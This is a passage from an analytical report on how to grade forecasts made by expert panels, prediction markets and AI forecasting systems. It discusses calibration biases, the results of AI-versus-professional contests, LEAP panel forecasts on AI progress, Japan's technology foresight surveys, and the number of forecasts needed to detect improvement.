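The results were worse in some of the areas that matter most to governments. The crowds overestimated the probability of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the probability of events connected with elections. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an overall figure. Suppose a crowd gives a 30% chance to each of 1,000 events in wars and 1,000 in elections. If 250 of the war events and 350 of the election events happen, the overall rate is 30% and the crowd looks perfect.

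Perfectly calibrated forecasts can still be beaten, contrary to the economist Alex Tabarrok's claim that you "Can't beat that" when events given a probability of *p*% happen about *p*% of the time (Tabarrok (2026), *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*). Anna's rain forecasts, for example, were perfectly calibrated but had no discrimination at all. For the same reason, calibration alone doesn't support the suggestion in the study's preprint, *The knowability of the future*, that the future may be "statistically knowable" earlier than people assume. Supporting it also requires good discrimination early in a question's life.

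*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) measures the calibration of market prices with a slope, where 1 is ideal and higher numbers mean prices are too close to 50%. On Polymarket the slope averaged 1.06 for sports and 1.45 for politics. On Kalshi, a political contract priced at 70 cents a week before the outcome corresponded to a real chance of about 83%. The average slope also rose with the forecast horizon, from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 more than a month ahead. This matters for comparisons with panels, which usually forecast much further ahead than a month.

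If a crowd has a known bias, a panel can beat it without special insight. Suppose technology events that a crowd gives a 40% chance happen 30% of the time. A panel that took ten points off each of those forecasts would score better. A grader should therefore also compare the panel with a corrected version of the crowd, estimating the correction from older questions.

These crowds expected too much of technology, while the tournament's forecasters expected too little of AI. The two findings are compatible because "technology" covers many things besides AI test scores, and a market question about whether a company will release a product by March can resolve to "no" because of a short delay. It would be a mistake to apply the crowds' average error to every technology question.

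The way researchers collect questions can also distort calibration. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can be settled as "yes" in 2026, but usually can't be settled as "no" until 2030. Anyone who grades all the settled questions in 2026 will therefore overcount events that happened. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) found that just 35 of 2,018 Metaculus questions had been settled while their deadlines were still in the future. Including those 35 made events seem 1.47 percentage points more frequent at a given forecast. A grader should wait for the original deadline, even when the answer is already known.

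### AI forecasters

AI systems are now a serious comparator. Metaculus holds regular contests between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. These are the bot team's average scores per question against the professionals, where zero would be a tie:

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
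| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the latest gap between professionals and bots is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the best ten, so combining forecasts helps less when many of the forecasters are weak.

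Two sides can still differ when a test finds no significant difference between them. For the spring contest, *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% range of −4.87 to 2.37, which includes a modest lead for either side but excludes anything close to the 20-point gap of a year earlier.

The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. ForecastBench, the institute's forecasting test, continually adds new questions about the future. *The copier line* quotes the institute's statistics for Cassi, one of the best systems. If Cassi were exactly as good as the superforecasters, luck alone would produce a result at least this favourable to it 41% of the time. For the leading entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%.

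Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to this finding in *Not So Fast*. It argues that many of the questions are unlike those that decision-makers ask, because anyone could settle them with a sports database or climate records. It also suspects that AI systems copy the market prices that ForecastBench gives them on some questions. The forecasts of an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. The company has an interest in the answer, but other evidence supports its concern. *The copier line* finds that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than they would have by repeating the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it.

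Copying can't be the full explanation, though. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but did worse than the market on a harder set of questions. Combining its forecasts with the market's gave better results than the market alone, so the system must have added some information that the market price lacked. A panel could be tested the same way. A panel that is less accurate than a market is still worth having if averaging its forecasts with the market's gives better results than the market alone.

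Some people who doubted AI forecasters have changed their minds. Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says the models are now close to the best humans, and notes that bots held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer cup in August. He has since been working with a company that makes one of those bots.

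AI systems may be weaker on the kinds of question that panels often address. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. Experts he spoke to thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions. He also writes that human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. A panel on AI that only matched these forecasters would therefore still have a poor record on its subject.

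### Why old reports can't test an AI forecaster

An AI system given the 1990 estimate on Yugoslavia and asked for its own forecasts could not be fairly compared with the estimate, because the system has read about the wars that followed. It would score very well by remembering the outcome, and its score would not measure how well it could have forecast in 1990.

Telling an AI system to ignore everything after 1990 doesn't solve the problem of hindsight. Tetlock's experts couldn't accurately recall even their own earlier forecasts once they knew what had happened, and nobody can tell from an AI system's answer how much of it came from memory. The problem is worst for famous events, because the system's training data describes them thousands of times.

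Using a model whose training data ends before the report came out is better, but the developer's stated end date may be wrong, and later rounds of training can add newer facts. If the model can search the web, it may find a page updated after the event. The questions can also reveal the answer. A grader who asks in 2026 whether a little-known virus would cause a pandemic in 2020 probably chose that virus because it did.

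"No change" forecasts and trend extrapolation avoid this problem if the grader fixes the rules and uses only data from the time. This makes them the best comparators for old reports, along with any market prices or crowd forecasts recorded on the day. An AI system can be a fair comparator only for reports whose outcomes are still unknown, and its forecasts must be date-stamped the day the report comes out.

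## What can be graded so far in AI panels' forecasts

AI panels are so new that most of their forecasts can't be graded yet. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) started in June 2025 with 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of leading AI companies and policy researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year project, with surveys roughly every month. Most questions are about 2027, 2030, 2040 or later, and the institute doesn't seem to have published an accuracy report yet. But events have settled or nearly settled a few questions.

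### Two tests that moved faster than expected

LEAP's fourth wave ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025 and included a question about LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the "Hard" problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. Because the question is about the highest score, the 2026 result can't be lower than that, and the median forecast for 2026 is at least 19 percentage points too low.

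The experts still did better than a forecast of no change. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems and that the best earlier models had each solved one, or about 7%. Against a forecast that stayed at 7%, the median expert's skill is about 0.28 if the final figure for 2026 is 33%, and 0.14 if it is 60%.

GPT-5.2's 33% was five correct answers out of 15. A model that solves 14% of such problems in the long run would get five or more right about one time in 20, and the top score is more likely to be lucky when many models take the test. The earlier models had solved three different problems between them, so the reader thought the advance was smaller than it looked. The result suggests that progress was faster than the experts expected, but it is weak evidence of how much faster.

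The eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked about a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates how long software tasks take human experts, then works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In under three weeks, the best figure had risen by most of the amount that the median expert forecast for the eight months to the end of 2026.

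A simple extrapolation suggests what went wrong. If 1.5 hours doubles every seven months, it reaches 3.4 hours at the end of December, exactly the experts' median. If it doubles every four months, the faster of the two rates the UN's panel cites, it reaches 6.4 hours. The experts' forecast therefore matches the slower trend, whether or not any of them calculated it that way. Starting from May's 3.1 hours, the two rates give about 7 and 12 hours by the end of the year.

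The year-end figure may be hard to compare with the forecast, because METR has since changed its test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new assessment in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). May's 3.1 hours is therefore only a lower bound for the year-end result on the original test.

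Even on the original test, a model's time horizon in hours depends on the analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one mistake lowered recent models' horizons at 50% success by up to 20%. METR had also treated the human completion times as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in those times could plausibly raise or lower the models' horizons by a factor of 2.3. If that also holds at 80% success, May's 3.1 hours could be between 1.3 and 7.1. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so a forecast of how fast the horizon will double is safer to grade than one of how many hours it will reach.

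Doublings of the time horizon are not all equally difficult, though. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the figures for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

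LEAP's question about FrontierMath, a mathematics test, has a good rule for changes of this kind. If the test's developer alters the original problems, the institute will try to commission an evaluation on the April 2025 version. The same rule would suit the METR question. A grader could then score the forecast on the test the experts knew about and report the new test's result separately.

Forecasters can also be too quick to mark themselves wrong. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best 50% figure would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 60% range of about 15 to 40. In March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) that this already felt much too low, because a new model had reached about 12 hours. She may well turn out to be right. But 12 hours was only half her median, and the 95% range for that measurement, 5.3 to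 66 hours, contained her whole 60% range, so a grader in March should have recorded the question as open.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The forecasts below come from LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). The fourth column is a baseline that assumes one problem is solved every 25 years, the rate from 2000 to 2025, no matter who solves it.

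| Deadline (end of year) | Median expert | Middle half of experts | Baseline | Brier penalty for the median if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 3–20% | 9% | 0.81 |
| 2030 | 20% | 10–50% | 19% | 0.64 |
| 2040 | 60% | 30–81% | 46% | 0.16 |

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, found with AI, came little more than a year after the survey. In the ordinary sense, the forecast event has happened. The median expert had given it a 10% chance by the end of 2027, and even an expert more optimistic than 90% of the panel gave it less than a 50% chance. For the two nearer dates, the median forecast is almost the same as the baseline, so the typical expert seems to have expected progress with AI to be little faster than the old human pace.

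The official answer is less certain. Murphy and colleagues count the answer as "Yes" only if the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, reports that AI found a solution or that people found one with substantial help from AI. In the second case, a majority of five specialists must also agree that AI's contribution was original and important, and that people probably couldn't have made it without AI. If there are no credible reports from Clay, the answer is "No".

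Several experts argued that these rules made a "Yes" for 2027 or 2030 almost impossible, because Clay waits at least two years after a solution is published before awarding a prize. The gap was more than seven years for the one prize it has awarded. But the question only requires Clay to report a solution, which it could do long before it pays anyone. If Clay reports nothing until late 2028, the answer for 2027 will be "No", and the median expert's penalty for that date will be 0.01 instead of 0.81. The grader should publish both scores, because an expert could have received the lower penalty by understanding prize committees, without knowing anything about AI.

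Some of the more optimistic experts also had the wrong problem in mind. Many cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the seven. That turned out to be the Navier–Stokes problem, about the flow of fluids. Others pointed to AI's results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By contrast, one expert quoted the president of the Clay institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about any of the problems. A scoring rule grades only the probability, not the reasons for it, so an expert who gave 50% because of Navier–Stokes gets full credit for the Riemann hypothesis.

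One proof can't show that 10% was the wrong probability. Still, it also surprised forecasters with a year's more evidence, who in the summer of 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the problems that year.

### Predicting what the panel will say

LEAP's first wave described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. Under "slow" progress, AI is a useful assistant that can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. Under "rapid" progress, AI systems can surpass the best human minds, and no human freelance programmer can outperform them. In the first version of the report, the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance.

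The survey instead asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, in December 2030, choose each description as the best match. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal shows why the two questions can have different answers. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance of happening, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it does and 20% if it doesn't.

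| What she is asked for | Her best answer |
|---|---|
| The chance of rapid progress | 23% |
| The share of panellists choosing "rapid", scored by squared error | 36% |
| The same share, scored by absolute error | 20% |

The 36% is the average of the two possible shares, weighted by their chances. Under absolute error, the best answer would instead be the median, which is the more probable outcome, 20%. LEAP used squared error, so an expert who understood the question and the scoring should have answered 36%. Few people probably worked this out while reading a question more than three pages long. At least one superforecaster admitted that he had just given his own probability of rapid progress. Nobody can tell how many others did the same, so the 23% is hard to interpret under either reading.

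After titotal and another critic, Yarrow Bouchard, raised the problem, the institute corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that progress most closely matches the rapid scenario. The institute defended the question by arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was, but anyone can count the votes, so the forecast can be scored. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, added that the question lets a stubborn expert separate his prediction of what his colleagues will say from his own view. He also argued that the correction didn't greatly affect the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest of the report.

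Those reasons support asking how the panel will vote, but not asking only that. An expert who is sure that the panel will vote at random could give the same answer as one who trusts the panel completely, even if the two have very different views about AI. titotal suggests first asking directly for the probability of each scenario, and then how the panel will vote. The first answer shows what the expert believes, and the second can be scored.

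Bouchard also objected that even the "slow" scenario was too ambitious. It includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, and Bouchard put the chance of AI gaining all the abilities it describes by the end of 2030 at well under one in 1,000. Yet the same scenario has AI rarely producing new solutions to difficult scientific problems, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis already goes beyond that. A panellist in 2030 could find that AI has reached the rapid scenario in mathematics but not even the slow one in household robotics.

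This also matters for later waves, because LEAP has made many forecasts conditional on these scenarios. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert in the tenth wave expected 500,000 deaths a year from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow. A grader will have to decide which scenario happened before knowing which forecast to grade.

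### Surveys of AI researchers since 2016

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed many more AI researchers about when AI will reach various milestones. Its first survey, in 2016, had 352 respondents, and its 2023 survey had 2,778. Grace and colleagues published the first results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. Each year below is the one by which the researchers, taken together, gave a 50% chance that AI would reach the milestone.

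| Milestone in the 2016 survey | Expected year | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Not achieved by then |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players, watching only the screen | 2022 | In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players, but it did not play from video of the screen |
| Translate about as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | Probably achieved by then, though it depends on the languages |
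| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | Chatbots could do this by about 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | In 2025 DeepSeek's model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, where the best human score was 90 |

The researchers were too optimistic about laundry, and their language forecasts were roughly right or somewhat late. The StarCraft milestone came earlier than they forecast on a lenient reading and later on a strict one. Their largest error by far was in mathematics, where their forecasts were about 25 years too late. An average over the whole list would hide this, and would depend on how many mathematical milestones the organisers happened to include.

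The 2023 survey gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment website from scratch, write a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's, and download and fine-tune a language model on its own. That deadline is near, and AI agents in 2026 can probably do at least the website and fine-tuning tasks. A judge would need the survey's full wording to decide whether they meet the forecasts.

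The survey's most famous forecasts will take much longer to grade, and they are very sensitive to wording. In 2023 the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but they gave a 50% chance that every *occupation* would be fully automatable by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the second milestone should arrive no later than the first. The 69-year gap is much larger than most disagreements between groups of experts that such surveys report.

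### An early tournament on Metaculus

In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned shorter-term AI forecasts from the crowd on Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than four years. By June 2023, the site had clear answers to 69 of the 111 questions. Javier Prieto graded the forecasts on those questions in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023). The crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, in the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, in economic measures.

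This tournament shows that a crowd can underestimate AI's test scores while overestimating its spread through research and the economy. The tournament is now mainly of historical interest, since it closed before most people had heard of ChatGPT.

### Written assessments offer little to grade

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) plans to publish a report every five years for a century. The first, in 2016, described how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030, and many of its predictions aren't due yet. It discusses transport, health care, education and other areas at length but attaches few, if any, numerical probabilities to its predictions. The second, in 2021, includes notes on passages from the first. Few panels do this, and a grader can use the notes as evidence of what happened, although they aren't scores.

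The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it poses. Its first full edition, in January 2025, noted that experts disagreed about whether capabilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly in the coming months and years. This describes the disagreement honestly, but no outcome could prove it wrong. The UN panel's preliminary report has a similar weakness.

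The January 2025 edition also shows how quickly a report on AI can become dated. After its authors had finished writing, OpenAI announced results for a new model, o3, and Bengio added a note explaining that they were much stronger than those of any earlier model. The report lists what has changed since the previous edition, but grading would also require comparing those changes with what its authors had expected.

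Both series contain almost no forecasts that a grader can score without supplying a probability. That doesn't make the reports bad, because their main purpose is to describe the present. But unless the written panels change what they publish, surveys such as LEAP will provide nearly all the evidence on whether AI experts can forecast accurately.

### Why experts seem to keep underestimating AI

LEAP's experts made forecasts that were too low on programming, task length and mathematics, and the Forecasting Research Institute found the same error on AI tests in its 2022 tournament. This is probably partly because experts underestimate AI, but the forecasts that can be graded so far are not a fair sample.

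Benchmarks measure what AI developers find easiest to improve. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best when a computer can check the answer, as it often can in programming and mathematics. It works less well when success is hard to define. In a new assessment, METR asked models to design tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. If more of the panels' questions were about tasks that require judgement, the experts' record might be quite different.

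Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with figures from inside AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times those seen in OpenAI's own work and 41 times those seen in Google's. The comparison is rough, because the extrapolated lengths were estimated from a general index of AI ability, not measured directly by METR. It still suggests that someone could be much too cautious about benchmarks while being much too optimistic about ordinary research work.

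The error on benchmarks is not universal. A group of forecasters who made predictions for 2025 were about right on benchmarks as a whole, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. They underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much attention the public would pay to AI.

Early grading also distorts the sample, as it did with the Metaculus questions settled before their deadlines. A forecast of a record score can prove too low at any time before the deadline, but too high only once the deadline arrives. Grading LEAP now will therefore turn up many forecasts that were too low and hardly any that were too high, even if the panel is unbiased.

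The misses also share a cause. The same few models write programs, complete long software tasks and prove theorems, so a single year of faster progress than expected in those models would produce all three errors. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, three of them provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. The four AI questions in the 2022 tournament add an earlier period, but they overlap in the same way.

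The grades also depend on using the median forecast. A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance of AI helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on the hard programming problems by then. Across LEAP's first three waves, disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the forecasts. Some panellists were much less surprised than the median panellist, and the institute hopes to identify them. With so few questions resolved, though, it could easily mistake people who are always optimistic about AI for good forecasters.

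Some errors may come from the survey materials. Murphy and colleagues told respondents that generative AI assisted about 2% of American work hours, and the median expert predicted 18% by 2030. A later version of the source put the starting figure between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If respondents had seen 4.1%, they might have forecast a higher share. A grader should keep the background information with each question, because an expert who reasons well from a wrong starting point will still score poorly.

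A fairer test is only weeks away, because several LEAP questions about 2026 have little to do with benchmarks. They cover the capacity of the world's largest data centres and the share of inexperienced people among new hires at large technology companies, which the median expert expected to stay near 7%. For the value of AI companies per employee, the median expert's 50% range was $13 million to $21 million. Panellists also predicted how much American chatbot users would want to be paid to give up AI for a month, and the median answer was about $450. If the outcomes fall both above and below the medians, the experts' problem is mainly with benchmarks. If nearly all of them are higher, except perhaps the hiring figure, which many panellists expected AI to hold down, the case that experts generally underestimate AI will be much stronger.

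## Whether panels improve over successive rounds

Going by how many of their topics came true, Japan's technology surveys got steadily worse. Judges assessed each of the first five surveys just under twenty years after the experts had answered it, and the share of topics they rated fully realised fell from 28% to 10%. The figures come from the Institute for Future Engineering, which also sorted the topics by type:

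| Survey | Fully realised | At least partly realised | Topics expected soon | Topics about basic understanding or wide adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 64% | 24% | 20% |
| 1977 | 21% | 84% | 32% | 27% |
| 1982 | 20% | 71% | 27% | 33% |
| 1987 | 16% | 71% | 13% | 30% |
| 1992 | 10% | 68% | 2% | 33% |

By contrast, the share of forecasts realised at least in part jumped in 1977, then fell back, but was still slightly higher in 1992 than in 1971.

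Like the 70% figure for all five surveys, neither share measures whether the experts got their dates right. A survey in which most topics are forecast for more than twenty years ahead will have a low success rate after twenty years even if every date is correct.

The later surveys did contain more distant topics. Experts expected about a quarter of the topics in the 1971 survey to happen within roughly ten years, but almost none of those in the 1992 survey. To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose that in every survey 46% of the topics expected within ten years came fully true, along with 9% of the rest. The success rates would then be 18% for 1971, 21% for 1977, 19% for 1982, 14% for 1987 and 10% for 1992. The 46% and 9% come from fitting the 1977 and 1992 results, so only the other three surveys test the idea. The calculated rates are close to the actual ones for 1982 and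 1987, but the 1971 rate is ten points too low.

The high figure for 1971 must have another explanation. That survey had the fewest topics about basic understanding or wide adoption, and judges often rate adoption topics "partially realised". The judges also changed from one assessment to the next, and those who rated the first survey in 1989 may have been more generous. The institute adds that the few topics from 1992 that fully came true were important. The falling success rate is not evidence that the experts forecast worse in 1992 than in 1971, though none of this proves that they forecast as well.

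### Topics that the surveys repeated

Repeated topics avoid some of these problems. In 1977 the experts expected doctors to have practical ways of preventing metastasis, the spread of a cancer to other parts of the body, by 1993. The next three surveys, in 1982, 1987 and 1992, each listed the topic under two fields. The expected years were 1999 and 2003 in the first, 2002 and 2005 in the second, and 2007 and 2011 in the third. In the ninth survey, published in 2010, the experts expected a preventive drug by 2023 and its general use by 2032. The expected dates in these five surveys were all 13 to 22 years ahead.

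The wording of that topic changed slightly over the years. Yokoo's examples include five topics that consecutive surveys asked about in the same words:

| Topic | Expected year, earlier survey | Expected year, later survey |
|---|---|---|
| National emergency medical network | 1986 (asked in 1971) | 1990 (asked in 1977) |
| Traffic control for large metropolitan areas | 1983 (1971) | 1996 (1977) |
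| Effective measures against metastasis | 1999 and 2003 (1982) | 2002 and 2005 (1987) |
| Traffic control that tracks current conditions | 1998 (1987) | 2003 (1992) |
| Large amorphous solar cells over 20% efficient | 1998 (1987) | 2004 (1992) |

All five dates moved later, but a good forecaster should postpone a date somewhat as years pass without the technology arriving. Suppose an expert thinks a technology is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 20 years, so the median date is 10 years away. If five years pass without it and the expert learns nothing else, 15 possible years remain. The new median is 7.5 years away, which is 2.5 years later than the original date. By that standard, the revision on metastasis between 1982 and 1987 was reasonable. The 13-year postponement of traffic control suggests that the original date was far too early.

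Topics that stay on the list are also a biased sample, because a technology that has arrived tends to drop out or come back in a harder form. In 1971 the experts expected solar cell materials with an efficiency above 20% by 1984, and this happened. In the 1977 survey, the topic became the same efficiency at a thousandth of the price. For the latest assessment, the institute separated the topics that the 2001 survey had repeated unchanged from those with a higher target or a later stage of development. The unchanged topics would be a good place to look for signs that panels learn, as long as the grader also counts topics that were dropped because they had come true.

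### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of rounds requires giving each survey's forecasts the same amount of time to come true and having the same judges apply the same rule to all of them. Japan has two sets of ratings, and each meets only one of these conditions. The surveys in the table above were the same age when rated, but different people rated them in different years. In 2009 one set of panels rated all five surveys, when the 1971 forecasts were 38 years old and the 1992 forecasts only 17. A single group of judges could meet both conditions by judging whether each topic had come true within 17 years of its survey.

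The panel should also produce its forecasts the same way each time. Up to and including the ninth survey, Japan's published dates came from the second questionnaire, after the experts had seen each other's answers. For the tenth, which went out in 2014, the organisers used the first questionnaire to keep unusual opinions. Yokoo and Koshiba (2016), in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, found that the second questionnaire delayed about a fifth of the dates by two or three years. The tenth survey's published dates are therefore probably a little earlier than the old method would have given, and a grader comparing the two surveys could mistake this difference for a change of opinion.

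Some rounds also have easier questions than others. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) studied a three-year tournament on world events. The outcome that forecasters thought most likely happened 57% of the time in the first month and 76% of the time in the last month of the third year. This rise may partly reflect easier questions rather than learning, because the organisers kept adding new questions and accuracy varied widely between questions.

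A baseline helps correct for differences in question difficulty between rounds. Suppose a panel's Brier score worsens from 0.16 in one round to 0.18 in the next, while a simple baseline's score worsens from 0.20 to 0.25. The panel's skill, meaning its proportional improvement over the baseline, has risen from 0.20 to 0.28, so it probably did better on a harder set of questions. The baseline has to follow the same rule in both rounds, or the change in skill may come from a change in the baseline.

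The best questions for testing whether a panel improves are ones it can repeat in every round with the same wording and horizon, such as whether a certain country will have a coup in the next twelve months. Much of the difficulty then stays the same, although the world can still become less predictable between rounds.

### How many forecasts are enough?

Even a fair comparison can fail for lack of data. Suppose a panel's true Brier score improves by 0.02 from one round to the next, and the scores of single forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.25. A grader wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of that size, and uses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The number of independent forecasts needed in each round is:

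*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25² ÷ 0.02² ≈ 2,450

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The 2 is there because luck affects both rounds.

An improvement of 0.02 is larger than the gain from correcting the Canadian analysts' underconfidence, which was only about 0.014. A unit that corrected the same fault between rounds would therefore need even more forecasts to show it, and the Canadian study had only 1,514. Related forecasts also raise the number needed, to about 13,500 if each report has ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.5, as in the earlier example.

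A grader needs fewer questions if the panel answers the same ones in both rounds, because some questions are hard in every round. Comparing the panel's two scores on each question cancels out much of that shared difficulty. The number of questions needed falls from *n* to *n* × (1 − *r*), where *r* is the correlation between the scores in the two rounds.

| True improvement in Brier score | Different questions | Repeated questions, *r* = 0.5 | Repeated questions, *r* = 0.8 |
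|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2,450 | 1,230 | 490 |
| 0.05 | 390 | 200 | 80 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 50 | 20 |

The easiest way to get highly correlated scores is to repeat a question with the same deadline, but this gives the later round an advantage. If LEAP asked in 2026 and again in 2028 whether an event would happen by 2030, both forecasts would share one outcome, so their scores would be closely related. However, the second forecast would have half the horizon and two more years of news, so it should be better even if the panel had learned nothing about forecasting. Setting a later deadline each round is fairer, but the questions then have separate outcomes, so the correlation will usually be lower and the saving smaller.

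Most panels will never make enough forecasts for graders to detect a small improvement between two rounds. Graders could still detect a large improvement, or a gradual one over many rounds.

### Experience, training and feedback

Moore and colleagues studied a forecasting tournament with far more data than any panel. IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, ran the tournament, in which 2,860 people made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions. Participants regularly saw their Brier scores and leaderboard rankings, but those with three years of experience were no better calibrated than those with one.

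The forecasters had little room to improve because they were well calibrated from the start. On average they were 65.4% sure of their answers and right 63.3% of the time. The researchers also left out the superforecasters in the second and third years, who were the people most likely to have learned a lot. On the other hand, the people who stayed for three years may have been keener than those who left, which would make experience look more helpful than it was. The result is good evidence that experience alone doesn't do much for typical forecasters who already get regular feedback. It is weaker evidence about people who start out badly calibrated and have never seen a score, as is true of most panellists.

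The organisers randomly assigned some people to a one-hour online training course on past frequencies, averaging opinions and the danger of overconfidence. Among people working alone, the course reduced overconfidence from about four percentage points to two, and the benefit lasted for the whole forecasting year. Most of the change came from a 1.4-point fall in confidence, while accuracy rose by 0.8 points. Working in a team raised accuracy by about two points. But these teams met only online and existed only to forecast, and their members could each give a different probability. Experts who have to agree on a single text and will work together again may not get the same benefit.

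A trial with intelligence analysts shows how training can seem to work better than it does. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a three-to-four-hour commercial course. The analysts answered 20 true-or-false questions about city populations and said how sure they were. They also gave 90% ranges for the populations of 20 cities.

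Before the course, the analysts were overconfident about the ranges and underconfident on the true-or-false questions. Afterwards, their ranges were much better, but they were even more underconfident on the true-or-false questions. Their average bias across both tasks fell from 21 points of overconfidence to one point, which looks nearly perfect only because the two errors cancel out. Analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly made people less confident, without making them better at knowing when to be confident.

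Training that makes forecasters more cautious helps a panel whose ranges are too narrow but harms one that is already too cautious, as the Canadian analysts were in their real forecasts. A panel therefore needs to know which way it errs before it chooses a course. The trial had no untrained group for comparison. Most analysts took the second test within a few days of finishing the course, so it is unclear how long the effect lasts.

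Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. Kelly and Mandel also mention experienced bridge players and people who bet on horse races, and all three groups quickly find out whether they were right. A forecaster who estimates the chance of rain once a day has 2,450 results in less than seven years. Feedback may not fully explain weather forecasters' calibration, since they also have good computer models and see similar situations repeatedly, advantages that a panel on new technologies lacks.

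In several of the studies that Kelly and Mandel review, people became better calibrated when they learned how their confidence compared with how often they were right. Giving people only the correct answers had less consistent results and sometimes made them overcorrect. Japan's assessments are closer to this second kind of feedback, because the experts learn which topics came true, but the surveys collected no probabilities to compare with the outcomes.

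### Better knowledge without better calibration

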